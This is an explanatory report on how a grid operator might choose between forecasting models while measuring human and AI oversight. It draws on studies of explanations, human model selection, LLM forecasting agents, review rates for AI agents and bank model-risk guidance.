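| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
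| Recognise corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows are small enough to be chance, though the study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The second experiment included a placebo, an explanation that belonged to a different forecast. With it, 45.8% of judgments were correct. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, so most of the extra confidence seems to have come from having some text to read. (The rise with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.)

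The last row is the most worrying for oversight. The researchers changed recent consumption to values that made no sense for the season, and the explanations described the resulting forecasts as if nothing was wrong. With the explanations, the share of corrupted inputs that the language models caught fell by half, so more faults would get through. False alarms also fell, from 5% to about 2%, so the explanations may have made the language models more willing to approve everything, without making them worse at telling good inputs from bad ones.

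Human overseers may react differently. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would mislead people even more, but they didn't test this, and both language models were at least a year old when the study appeared. Whoever the reader is, a test of explanations should include faulty inputs and count how many the reader catches. The researchers also suggest a separate warning for unusual inputs, shown before the explanation so that the explanation doesn't lead the reader to dismiss it.

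### Ease of correction

An overseer who knows that a forecast is wrong still has to change it by the right amount. Triebe and colleagues give the example of a hurricane that has disconnected part of the grid. With a separate forecast for each node, staff can multiply the forecasts for the affected nodes by a factor between zero and one, and the regional total updates automatically. In a lockdown, when fewer people are commuting, they could weaken the model's weekday pattern and leave the temperature effect alone. With an opaque model that produces only a regional total, they would have to estimate the whole change themselves.

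However, staff could also use the node forecasts to correct a total from a different system. The grid operator could therefore use model A and run model B beside it to estimate the size of corrections. How easy a model is to correct depends partly on the tools around it.

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) asked pulp-mill operators how they would like to correct a forecast. They interviewed five, designed features with six, and had three others try a prototype. The operators saw little point in rating forecasts, because this would help the AI without helping them run the mill. They preferred a graph where they could drag in a planned action or an outside factor, such as damp wood chips, and see the forecast recalculated, which makes the correction useful immediately. The groups were small and the final test used a design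 prototype, so the study shows what operators want but not how quickly or accurately they would correct a real forecast.

A grid operator could measure how well overseers can correct forecasts by giving them 20 past faults with known causes. It could record how long each correction takes, how far the corrected forecast is from actual demand, and whether the overseer changed anything by accident. The time should include finding the cause and getting permission, which may take longer than typing the new number. Shorter times are better only up to a point, because making corrections easier also makes it easier to enter bad ones.

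### Stability and the work of monitoring

If the operator reruns a model during the afternoon, the schedulers get several forecasts for the same hour. Suppose the forecasts for 6 pm tomorrow are 1,000, 1,060, 990 and 1,050 MW, and actual demand turns out to be 1,020 MW (all invented figures). Successive forecasts differ by about 63 MW on average, but the last is less accurate than the first. Schedulers who acted on each update would have started and stopped power stations unnecessarily, and an overseer would find it hard to tell a real fault from the usual changes between forecasts.

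Stability by itself is a poor aim because a model that ignored all new information would be perfectly stable. The operator should look at whether the revisions reduce the error. It should also check how much the forecast changes when somebody retrains the model and leaves the inputs alone. Triebe and colleagues expect to retrain theirs every few days or weeks, and an overseer who has learned a model's habits could find that they have changed overnight. (They also use the word "stability", but for similar accuracy across utility areas.)

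Monitoring work is the easiest criterion to quantify. If the model's ranges allowed an overseer to review only the 20 most uncertain regional forecasts, the daily review would take one hour instead of five. The operator should add the time for investigating alarms and maintaining the model, since different staff may do this work.

Forecasting every node makes this problem much worse. Triebe and colleagues estimate that fitting one model per node would multiply the number of models more than a hundredfold, so they trained one model on many nodes. Staff would normally watch the total for each utility area and look at individual nodes only when necessary. This saves time but can hide faults. In one example week, errors at the nodes grew around noon on Friday, but the error in the total fell because the node errors cancelled out. Any estimate of monitoring hours therefore needs a note of what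 staff will not routinely monitor.

### Minimum requirements or a weighted score

With six measures for each model, the operator needs some way to reach a decision. A common method is to convert each measure to a score between 0 and 1, give each criterion a weight, and add up the results. Here is a simple version with two criteria:

| (invented scores) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 |
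| Interpretability | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, model A gets 0.6 and model B gets 0.8. If accuracy has weight $w$ and interpretability has the rest, model A wins only if:

$$0.9w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.8w + 0.8(1-w)$$

This simplifies to $0.6w > 0.5$, so accuracy must carry more than 83% of the weight. Somebody who prefers model A can choose 85% and somebody who prefers model B can choose 80%, and both can present the result as a calculation. The score can't be used to decide which of them is right, because somebody has to choose the weights before it can be calculated.

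The 83% also depends on how the operator turned megawatts into points. Model A's error is 40 MW and model B's is 42 MW, and the figures above come from an accuracy scale on which 38 MW scores 1 and 58 MW scores 0. If the scale ran from 0 to 100 MW, the accuracy scores would be 0.60 and 0.58, and accuracy would need more than 96% of the weight for model A to win. If the better model scored 1 and the worse one 0, as is common, accuracy would need only 33%. An accuracy weight of 80% therefore means very little without the scale.

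The operator has to justify the weights by the criteria's practical effects. At the 83% threshold, the operator treats 2 MW of average error as worth half the interpretability scale. Whether that trade is fair depends on whose losses count and on how much error overseers can prevent because they understand model B better. The operator can measure the error prevented by testing each model together with its overseers. The operator should set the weights before anyone sees the scores, then check whether the exact numbers change the result. If all the weights that those involved can defend fall between 50% and 75% on the original scale, model B wins and they don't need to agree on one figure.

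When criteria are minimum requirements, a high score on one can't make up for failing another. Triebe and colleagues in effect set a minimum requirement when they excluded opaque models at the start. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires documentation of when users can decline to use a system or correct its decisions, and of what they can do when it stops working normally. Checking for this documentation is easy, but a supplier could meet the requirement by documenting a correction procedure that takes all night.

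A minimum requirement can also be as arbitrary as a weight. If the operator requires an interpretability score of 0.5, model A is excluded even if its forecasts are perfect. If the operator requires 0.3, both models pass and the operator can choose the more accurate one. With a minimum of 0.5, a model that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, although no overseer would notice the difference.

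Requirements make most sense where the job itself sets the limit. If the schedulers receive a forecast at 4 pm and commit generation at 5 pm, an overseer has one hour to find and correct a fault. A model whose faults typically take two hours to find and correct fails, even if it is 2 MW more accurate. The operator could apply a few limits of this kind first, then compare the remaining models in megawatts and staff hours, and use weights only for whatever it can't express in those units. It may find that no model passes, whereas a weighted score alone would still have ranked one first.

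## How well people choose between forecasting models

Many forecasting packages can choose a model automatically, but few organisations seem to use this feature. Paul Goodwin reports its low take-up in a 2025 retrospective for Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, and says spreadsheets still appear to be the most common forecasting software.

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons why managers prefer to choose models themselves. Automatic procedures tend to switch models between planning periods, which can change the shape of the forecasts and make users trust the system less. Managers also tend to believe they understand their business better than the software does, so they may insist on a seasonal model when the data show no seasonal pattern. Employers often judge forecasters by whether they take action on the forecasts.

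Petropoulos and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether managers choose well between forecasting models, so they ran a large experiment.

### An experiment with 693 people

Of the more than 900 people recruited, 693 finished the task: 487 students, 90 forecasting practitioners, 44 researchers and 72 others. Most students took part in an optional class exercise, while other participants came through LinkedIn groups and forecasting blogs. Each of the top 20 performers would get £50. The practitioners came from many industries, but only three worked in energy.

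Each participant worked through 32 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The screen showed five years of data, and the researchers kept the sixth year hidden to score the choices. Participants chose from four versions of exponential smoothing, a family of simple models that give recent observations more weight than old ones. The first forecasts a flat line, the second adds a seasonal pattern, the third adds a trend that gradually levels off, and the fourth adds both.

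The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two tasks. In the first, 341 people looked at a graph of each model's forecasts and picked a model from a list. In the second, 352 people ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw seasonality, with extra graphs to help them. Their two answers determined the model, and the software redrew the forecast after each change.

The benchmark was an algorithm that always chose the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC). In some rounds participants could also see each model's AIC value, but this made little difference to how accurately they chose.

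### People avoided the worst models

For each series, a choice earned three points if the chosen model was the best of the four in the hidden year, two if it was second, one if it was third and none if it was last. The researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

The people who ticked boxes scored about as well as AIC on average. The people who picked from a list did worse, and only about a quarter of them matched the average score of those who ticked boxes. Individual scores ranged from 32 to 83.

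The researchers selected the series so that AIC chose the best model for exactly half of them. People were significantly better than AIC at avoiding the worst model, especially when they ticked boxes. People who ticked boxes had roughly the same average score as AIC, so AIC must have done better than they did on the series where it avoided the worst model. An organisation that fears one terrible choice more than several mediocre ones might prefer to have people choose.

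The measures of forecast error give a more mixed result:

| How the model was chosen | Average signed error | Average percentage error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −2.91% | 24.52% | 1.104 |
| By AIC | −5.93% | 24.59% | 0.971 |
| By a person, from a list | −1.52% | 23.48% | 1.031 |
| By a person, by ticking boxes | −2.45% | 23.30% | 0.982 |

A negative signed error means the forecasts were too high on average. People's choices were less biased than AIC's and had lower percentage errors. But on mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the people who picked from a list did about 6% worse than AIC, and those who ticked boxes did roughly as well as AIC.

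People at their best matched AIC on MASE and beat it on the two percentage errors. MASE is probably the better guide, because AIC did clearly better than random choice on it. On the percentage errors, AIC did no better than random choice, even though it chose the best model for half the series. Percentage errors can depend heavily on a few series with low values.

### Seeing too many patterns

The models that people chose help to explain the scores. These shares come from adding up the researchers' figures for the four models:

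| | Included a trend | Included seasonality | Included neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 22% | 47% | 47% |
| People picking from a list | 49% | 65% | 17% |
| People ticking boxes | 54% | 57% | 18% |
| Best model in the hidden year | 44% | 44% | 34% |

AIC selected models with a trend too rarely, perhaps because it penalises every extra parameter. People included a trend too often. The flat line was the best forecast for about a third of the series, but they chose it only about half that often. When they had to consider trend and seasonality separately, they chose seasonal models less often, but still too often.

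Forecast accuracy depended little on who chose the model. In the researchers' statistical analysis, differences between series accounted for about 82% of the variation in MASE, and differences between participants for about 0.3%. Practitioners and students performed similarly, except that practitioners did significantly better on MASE when ticking boxes. Switching from the list to the boxes lowered MASE by about 0.05, more than the standard deviation between participants (0.03). An organisation that wants better choices should therefore probably improve how it presents the choice before it looks for more skilled forecasters.

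### Averaging the choices

The researchers also averaged the forecasts from each participant's chosen model with those from the model selected by AIC, giving each half the weight. The averaged forecasts beat AIC alone on MASE for 90% of participants and on percentage error for 99%. Averaging also reduced the effect of poor choices. Among participants who ticked boxes, the gap in MASE between the best and worst shrank from 0.314 to 0.136.

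Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If actual demand is 1,000 MW and two models forecast 1,040 and 970 MW, one is 40 MW too high and the other is 30 MW too low, but the average forecast is only 5 MW too high.

The researchers then pooled several people's choices. Each person had one vote, and each model's weight in the combined forecast was its share of the votes. For example, if three of the grid operator's staff vote for a model that forecasts 1,000 MW and two vote for one that forecasts 1,050 MW, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,050 = 1,020 MW.

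About three-quarters of pairs beat AIC on all three error measures, and groups of five almost always did. Adding more people stopped improving the results at around 20. Using only the model with the most votes still beat AIC on average, but it was less accurate than weighting the models by their votes, and its results varied a lot between groups.

These are impressive results, but averaging can improve forecasts without any people. Fortunately, the researchers included several averages that need no human choice:

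| Combination | Average percentage error | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| AIC's choice and one person's choice | 22.93% | 0.930 |
| All four models, weighted by AIC | 23.39% | 0.931 |
| AIC's two best models | 23.12% | 0.921 |
| All four models, weighted equally | 21.96% | 0.985 |
| Five people's choices (ticking boxes) | 21.68% | 0.903 |

Averaging AIC's two best models lowered MASE to 0.921, from 0.971 for AIC's single choice. This was slightly better than averaging AIC's choice with one person's. Five people lowered MASE further, to 0.903, so roughly three-quarters of their improvement over AIC's single choice could be had without human judgment. The remaining quarter may still be worth having for an important forecast.

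The grid operator could also average the forecasts from models A and B. Their mean absolute errors are 40 and 42 MW, so an equally weighted average can't have a mean absolute error above 41 MW. The error would be lower if the models sometimes erred in opposite directions.

The disadvantage of averaging is that overseers would have to understand two models. A fault that adds 200 MW to model A's forecast would add only 100 MW to the average if model B were working normally. The smaller error does less damage but is harder to spot. If the two models never failed on the same forecast, such faults would affect ten forecasts a day instead of five.

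### Where the experiment stops being a guide

The most obvious limitation is the choice of series. AIC found the best model for half of them, compared with 36% across the wider competition. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that this favoured the algorithm, so the experiment may understate how well people compare with it. That is reasonable if we count best choices. But AIC's percentage errors were no better than random choice, which suggests that some of its wrong choices produced very large errors on these 32 series. Its wrong choices may have produced smaller errors on other series, so it is hard to be sure whether the hand-picked series favoured people or the algorithm overall.

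Participants also had no business context. A sales manager choosing a model usually knows what the product is and whether a competitor has just left the market. This knowledge could make managers better than the participants at recognising a real trend, but having bosses and sales targets could make them worse.

The four models were simple, and they differed in features that anybody can see on a graph. By contrast, models A and B might both capture the weekly pattern in electricity demand and produce nearly identical lines on a normal day. Nobody could tell from those lines which model forecasts better when the weather feed breaks, and there would be no obvious features to check for.

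The experiment scored choices only by accuracy. A participant who chose a slightly less accurate model because overseers could correct it more easily would have been marked wrong, even though that might be the right decision for the grid operator. The results therefore don't show how well people weigh accuracy against control.

Choosing models took people about half an hour, or a minute per series. That is practical for 100 regions, but not for a large retailer with millions of products. The researchers recommend having around five managers choose models for the items that are both important and hard to forecast, and leaving the rest to software.

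### Learning from a track record

People may choose better if they can see how the models performed in the past. De Baets and Harvey (2020), in *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, asked 191 people to select the model they thought performed best. Their choices produced better forecasts than an average of the models' outputs. Participants chose best when the models differed greatly in quality and the data had little noise.

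This seems to conflict with the 2018 experiment, where an equal average of all four models did about as well as the participants who ticked boxes on MASE and better on percentage error. The gap in quality between the models could explain this. If one model misses by 40 MW and another by 200 MW in the same direction, their average misses by 120 MW, so anyone who can recognise the better model will beat the average. Models A and B are only 2 MW apart, so the better one is hard to recognise and the operator would lose little by averaging them.

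In a second experiment, De Baets and Harvey asked 161 people to make their own forecast, showed them a model's forecast as advice and let them revise. Better models influenced the final forecasts more, and participants followed good models more readily as they gained experience. People can evidently learn which model to trust if they see its record.

Labels can also mislead people. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* reports experiments in which labels influenced whether people chose a human forecast or an algorithm's. The grid operator could hide the names of its candidate models while staff compare them, so that seeing "AI" in a name doesn't affect their choice.

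People can be swayed by numbers too. Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025), in *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models*, studied how well people set the parameter of simple exponential smoothing, the version that forecasts a flat line. This parameter, $\alpha$, determines how quickly the model responds to new data:

$$\text{new level} = \alpha \times \text{latest value} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{old level}$$

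Suppose the old level is 1,000 MW and today's demand is 1,100 MW. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the forecast for tomorrow rises to 1,010 MW, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it rises to 1,050 MW. The right setting depends on whether today's increase will last, which a person might know. Petropoulos and Spiliotis found that judgment could improve accuracy on this task, but that people were prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. Software that displays a default value for $\alpha$ may therefore influence the choice even if users can change it.

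### Turning the human method into a rule

AIC and held-out tests both compare a model's forecasts with what happened on the same dates. Somebody looking at a graph can also judge whether the forecast for next year looks like a plausible continuation of the past. Petropoulos and Siemsen (2023), in *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, turned this judgement into a statistical rule that compares forecasts for future dates with actual values from earlier dates, and favours models whose forecasts resemble the history.

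To see why this might help, consider a series that rises by an amount $\gamma$ in every second period and falls back again, with random noise on top. One model forecasts only the average level, and another also includes the alternating pattern, so the second is correct. The researchers used AICc, a version of AIC with a correction for short series. In the supplement to their paper, Petropoulos and Siemsen show that AICc will on average favour the correct model only if:

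$$\ln\left(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{4\sigma^2}\right) > \frac{2(n-1)}{(n-2)(n-3)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of observations. The left side measures how strong the pattern is compared with the noise. The right side comes from the penalty for an extra parameter, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

If $\gamma$ is 10 and there are 20 observations, the right side is about 0.124, and AICc favours the correct model only if $\sigma$ is below about 13.7. With 80 observations, this limit rises to about 30.6. AICc can therefore miss a real pattern in a short and noisy series.

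Petropoulos and Siemsen simulated short and long series at many noise levels, with 1,000 series for each combination. When a short series had a trend or seasonal pattern, their rule selected the correct model more often than AICc or a held-out test did. When a series had neither, the rule selected an unnecessarily complex model more often than AICc did. The human participants in 2018 made the same mistake, so the rule seems to have a weakness of human judgment as well as its strength.

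The researchers expected smaller differences on real data, where patterns change over time. They gathered 103,830 real series and found evidence that choosing models by this rule can improve forecasts. But only 414 were hourly, so the evidence is stronger for monthly sales than for hourly electricity demand.

If software can judge whether a forecast looks plausible, a person has to add something the software lacks, such as knowledge of events that aren't in the data or authority to decide what the forecast is for. The participants in 2018 had no such knowledge or authority.

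### Language models that choose the model

Some newer systems use a large language model to choose the forecasting model. *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) describes an open-source example that follows a human forecaster's routine. The language model first checks the data for trend, seasonality and stability over time. It then proposes candidate models and tests them on past data, starting with simple statistical models and moving to more complex ones only if necessary. Finally, it picks the model with the best results, produces the forecast and explains its choice in ordinary language.

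The user supplies the data and the question, chooses the language model, and can ask about the reasons for each step. The user can also bypass the language model and run specific forecasting models directly.

TimeCopilot had the best overall performance among the publicly reproducible entries on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 24 datasets and more than 144,000 series, for about $24 of computing. This entry took the median of the forecasts from three large pre-trained models. The result is good evidence for combining models, but it doesn't show whether the language model makes good choices. Garza and Rosillo also report no test with users, so we don't know whether the explanations would help somebody notice a bad choice.

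*Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing model choice, though no person took part in the decisions. The researchers trained a language model to select tools and forecasting models by rewarding it for accurate results. The system had the lowest squared error on most of ten benchmark datasets, but it also revises the forecasts after choosing a model, so selection may explain only part of that result.

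As these systems take more steps, it gets harder to know where a forecast came from. *CastWorld* (2026) provides a test environment in which a language model has 49 tools and selects which version of a forecast to submit. Its log separates each tool's output from the language model's choices. A grid overseer would need a similar log to tell whether an odd figure came from the forecasting model or from a later step.

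### What CastClaw leaves to its users

*CastClaw* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep people involved. A user states in ordinary language what to forecast, how far ahead and under what constraints. A language model then decides whether to run a tool, try another candidate, ask the user a question or stop. During the run, the user can correct the task, add a constraint, suggest a hypothesis, ask for another check or end the process. The software limits the number of trials and pauses for human review if repeated trials bring no improvement.

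According to CastClaw's user guide, the user should also check the proposed types of model, the range of settings to search and the notes on risks before the run continues. This may be the most important decision left to a person, because the language model can search only the options that remain. If the grid operator wants a model that its overseers can interpret, this is the time to exclude the others, because a search for low error won't necessarily do so.

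CastClaw tests proposed adjustments on past data before using them. In one example from Nord Pool, a European electricity market, the user supplied a 24-hour forecast and the language model proposed an adjustment. The adjustment raised the mean squared error from 0.0014 to 0.0031 on past data reserved for the test, so the system rejected it and kept the user's forecast.

The same test applies to ideas from people, which is sensible when somebody thinks they have spotted a recurring pattern. It works less well when they know about something new. If a large factory will close tomorrow for the first time, no past data can show that lowering the forecast is right. The user could enter their figure as a hard constraint, which the system can't silently overwrite, but then the figure apparently isn't tested at all.

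Tao and colleagues compared CastClaw with 16 other methods on five sets of electricity prices. CastClaw had the lowest error on every set, and its mean absolute error was on average 18.6% lower than the strongest competitor's. They also ran it on electricity demand data from a province in North China, but only to check that it could complete the task.

Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from people. Tao and colleagues write that they would need repeated controlled runs to attribute the gains to particular parts of the system, including human intervention, and they leave user studies to future work. The basic test would run the same tasks with and without a user, keeping the candidate models and the limit on trials the same. It should also include a plain average of those models, since averaging alone produced most of the gain that five people achieved in 2018.

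## Building oversight into the selection decision

Overseers may catch more faults with one forecasting model than with another. If the difference is large enough, the less accurate model gives the better forecasts once people have corrected them. The easiest way to choose a model is to compare errors on past data and then assign someone to oversee the most accurate one, but this doesn't show how well people correct each model. To find that out, an organisation has to measure each model together with its overseers before it decides.

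### Adding the overseer to the error

After overseers have done their work, the average error has three parts: the model's ordinary error, the faults that overseers missed, and the damage they did to sound forecasts. As a formula:

$$E = e + p(1-h)x + (1-p)fd$$

Here $e$ is the mean absolute error without faults, $p$ is the fault rate, $h$ is the hit rate and $x$ is the extra error in a faulty forecast. In the last term, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $d$ is the average error that a needless override adds.

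Suppose the grid operator's overseers catch 20% of model A's faults and 60% of model B's, because B is easier to interpret. With either model, they also override 5% of the sound forecasts and add 20 MW of error each time. For model A, this gives:

$$30 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 200 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 38.95 \text{ MW}$$

| (invented figures, in MW) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error without faults | 30 | 32 |
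| Error from missed faults | 8 | 4 |
| Error from needless overrides | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model and overseer together | 38.95 | 36.95 |
| Model alone | 40 | 42 |

Model A's error is 2 MW lower than model B's when the models run alone but 2 MW higher when they run with overseers, because the overseers cut model B's error by 5.05 MW and model A's by only 1.05 MW. If the overseers caught fewer than 9.5% of a model's faults, they would make its forecasts worse, because their needless overrides would add more error than their corrections removed.

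The needless overrides cost the same with both models, so they don't affect the comparison. Model B wins if:

$$32 + 10(1-h_B) < 30 + 10(1-h_A)$$

This simplifies to $h_B - h_A > 0.2$, so model B's hit rate must be more than 20 percentage points above model A's, whatever model A's rate is. An operator that doesn't know the hit rates can still ask whether a gap that large is plausible.

### What model B's lead depends on

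The calculation includes several assumptions that favour model B. Changing them one at a time shows how much room there is:

| Assumption | Value used | Models tie at |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the extra error that a correction removes | 100% | 50% |
| Fault rate of both models | 5% | 2.5% |
| False-alarm rate with model B | 5% | about 15.5% |

The first is the most doubtful. An overseer who notices that a weather feed has failed knows that the forecast is wrong, but may have little idea what the right figure is. If corrections remove only half the extra error, both models end up at 39.95 MW. (Model B might also be easier to correct well, in which case it would keep some of its lead.)

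The fault rate matters because overseers can only make up model B's 2 MW disadvantage by catching faults, and they have few chances to do so when faults are rare. The false-alarm rate could also differ between the models, because a model that displays its reasoning gives overseers more to disagree with, and some of their disagreements will be mistaken.

The formula also treats all faults as equally easy to catch. If overseers mostly notice the largest ones, they remove more error than the hit rate suggests. The formula leaves out staff time, and it counts a 200 MW miss as ten times as bad as a 20 MW miss, although only the larger one might cause a power cut. If the operator is worried about power cuts, it should look at large errors separately.

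### Comparing AI systems by the review they need

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on AI agents, language-model systems that carry out a task in several steps. The researchers, mostly at Scale AI, held the target fixed and asked how much human review each system needed to reach it.

The task was to audit hospital records. In one type of case, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. If its confidence reached a certain threshold, the verdict stood. If not, the case went to a clinician. The share of cases with a correct final result is:

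$$R = cs + (1-c)r$$

Here $c$ is the share of verdicts accepted without review, $s$ is the share of these accepted verdicts that are correct, and $r$ is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. A system whose confidence is low when it is wrong can have a high $s$ without sending many cases to review.

The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. For each system, they used 375 cases to find the threshold that needed the least review while reaching the target with five percentage points to spare. They froze that threshold and tested it on the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower bound of its estimated reliability, at 95% confidence, met the target.

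The paper mainly compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Without review, they got 72.8% and 72.5% of the first 375 cases right, respectively. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

These figures match the paper's detailed results, but they depend on an assumption. The study did not measure how well clinicians handled the cases sent to them. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would get 90% right, and then tried other values:

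| Target | Assumed success of review | GPT-5.4: share reviewed | Sonnet 5: share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 76% | 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 76% | 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| 71% | 90% | 12.5% (did not qualify) | 12.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 59.2% | 41.6% |

The difference between the two systems grows from almost nothing with perfect reviewers to 27 percentage points with weaker ones. Sonnet 5 needed less review in every row, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

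Reviewing even 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases may have been more than necessary. The threshold chosen for the 71% target sent only 12.0% of its cases to review and reached 81.7% on the second set of cases, with a lower bound of 78.3%. That would also have met the 76% target. Nobody could have known this when choosing the threshold, and picking that threshold after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the test.

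The appendix also contains an inconsistency. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of success, under which a correct verdict didn't count if the agent had made a serious procedural mistake. They write that this made both systems in the main comparison undeployable, but their results show both qualifying, with 46.9% of cases reviewed for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. The statement would be correct for two Gemini models in the same analysis, so it may be left over from an earlier draft.

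READY supports the general point that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a system works with people. It is weaker evidence for choosing model B, because the reviewers in READY are equally good with every system. The grid operator's overseers look at every forecast, and the operator needs to know whether an interpretable model makes them better at reviewing forecasts.

### Writing the criteria first

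The operator should write its criteria before anybody sees how the candidate models score. The criteria should cover at least the error above which a forecast counts as faulty, the test dates, the deadline for corrections, the formula for the joint error and any weights. The operator should also decide in advance how large a difference between models has to be to matter, because people who already know which model is ahead will find it hard to judge fairly whether a difference of 2 MW matters.

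The error limit needs particular care because raising it after the test can increase the hit rate without overseers catching any more faults. The smallest faults would then count as sound forecasts, and those are probably the ones that overseers missed most often.

Testing a choice on the data used to make it can be misleading, because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually owes part of its success to luck. In READY, when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, only 46% of the chosen thresholds qualified on new cases, across all the targets they tried. With the five-point margin, 95% did. Under READY's rules, nobody can adjust a failed threshold and retest it on the same cases. The grid operator could follow the same rule by developing its models on one year's data and testing them on the next year's. It would need a fresh test period if anybody changed a model after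 seeing the results.

Written criteria are a formality if they could justify choosing either model. For example, a determined supporter of either one could describe it as "accurate, reliable and easy to interpret". Criteria are also a formality if their author has already seen the models' scores, which can easily happen when the developers write the criteria.

### Keeping an evidence file

In *Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering*, Joonbakhsh, Rostami and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers often choose models by piecing together information from documentation, code repositories, forums and blog posts, which tend to favour popular or recent models over suitable ones. They propose a tool that matches a project's requirements to model features and keeps the evidence traceable. In 50 case studies, its recommendations were about as good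 as those of general AI assistants, but more consistent and easier to trace.

The grid operator needs only one file for both models, not a special tool. The file should contain the version of each model, the data, the results under each condition and the failures. It should also keep measurements separate from assumptions, as READY's records do. The 5% fault rate is a measurement if the operator has counted the faults. The claim that correcting a forecast removes all its extra error is an assumption, and somebody should be able to change it and recalculate the result.

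If a supplier refuses to share its code or training data, the operator can still run the model on the operator's own past data and put the results in the file. An operator that has only the supplier's brochure should record that it has no evidence of its own.

One way to check the file is to ask a colleague who wasn't involved to reproduce the joint error of both models from it. If the colleague can't get 38.95 and 36.95 MW, or can't find the tests that model B failed, the file only gives the appearance of oversight. A file compiled after the decision will usually have this problem, because its authors know which model they have to justify.

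### An independent reviewer

Developers have usually spent months on a model and want to see it used. Someone else should therefore rerun the main tests, question the assumptions and check that the developers didn't use the test data to build the model.

US bank regulators call this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made it a guiding principle for banks, which use models to forecast loan defaults, among other things. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.) It means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators named three ingredients:

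- incentives, which are stronger if the reviewer is separate from the developers and the bank's pay and culture support criticism
- competence, meaning the technical knowledge to do the analysis
- influence, which comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior managers

The model's users can't replace this reviewer. The 2011 guidance warned that users concentrate on whatever affects their own results and rarely object to errors that benefit them. For instance, schedulers blamed for shortages may complain about every low forecast and never mention the high ones.

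The 2011 text is no longer in force, although people may still cite it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026, replaced it. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the old guidance and the related booklet in its examiners' handbook.

The new text keeps effective challenge and requires much the same of the people who provide it: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But it gives less detail. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, contrasts it with the earlier guidance, which dealt at length with separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The regulators now write that a validation's quality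 depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

They have a point, because a separate department can approve everything without reading it, and a small organisation may not be able to afford one. However, the older list is still a better practical checklist for an organisation setting up a review, because it is easier to tell from outside whether the reviewer reports to the head of development than whether the review was rigorous.

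The new guidance also has limited force. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, so a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the OCC issued a separate framework for these on 4 November 2026, written for its examiners and creating no new requirements. That framework includes sections on human-in-the-loop controls and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). If a bank used a language model to choose among statistical models, the November framework would presumably cover the language model and the April guidance would cover the statistical models.

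None of this applies to an electricity grid operator, but the same idea is relevant there. The review is a formality if the reviewer's bonus depends on the launch date, if the reviewer gets two days and no access to the data, or if the developers can note an objection and proceed without addressing it.

### Being able to reject every candidate

A ranking always puts a model first, even if none is good enough, so the operator also needs to set a limit on the joint error. With a limit of 38 MW, model B would pass and model A would fail. With a limit of 36 MW, both would fail and the right decision would be to use neither.

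In READY, GLM-5.2 needed the least review for the 76% target. It reached 76.2% while sending only 10.9% of cases to a clinician, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did qualify, but only by sending every case to review, which amounts to not using its verdicts. An organisation that looked only at the list of systems that passed would miss how much review each system needed.

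The grid operator can reject both models only if it has something else to use. It could include its current forecasting method as a third candidate and work out the cost of using it for another six months. If the contract for the old system ends before the decision, the operator will in practice have to accept one of the new models.

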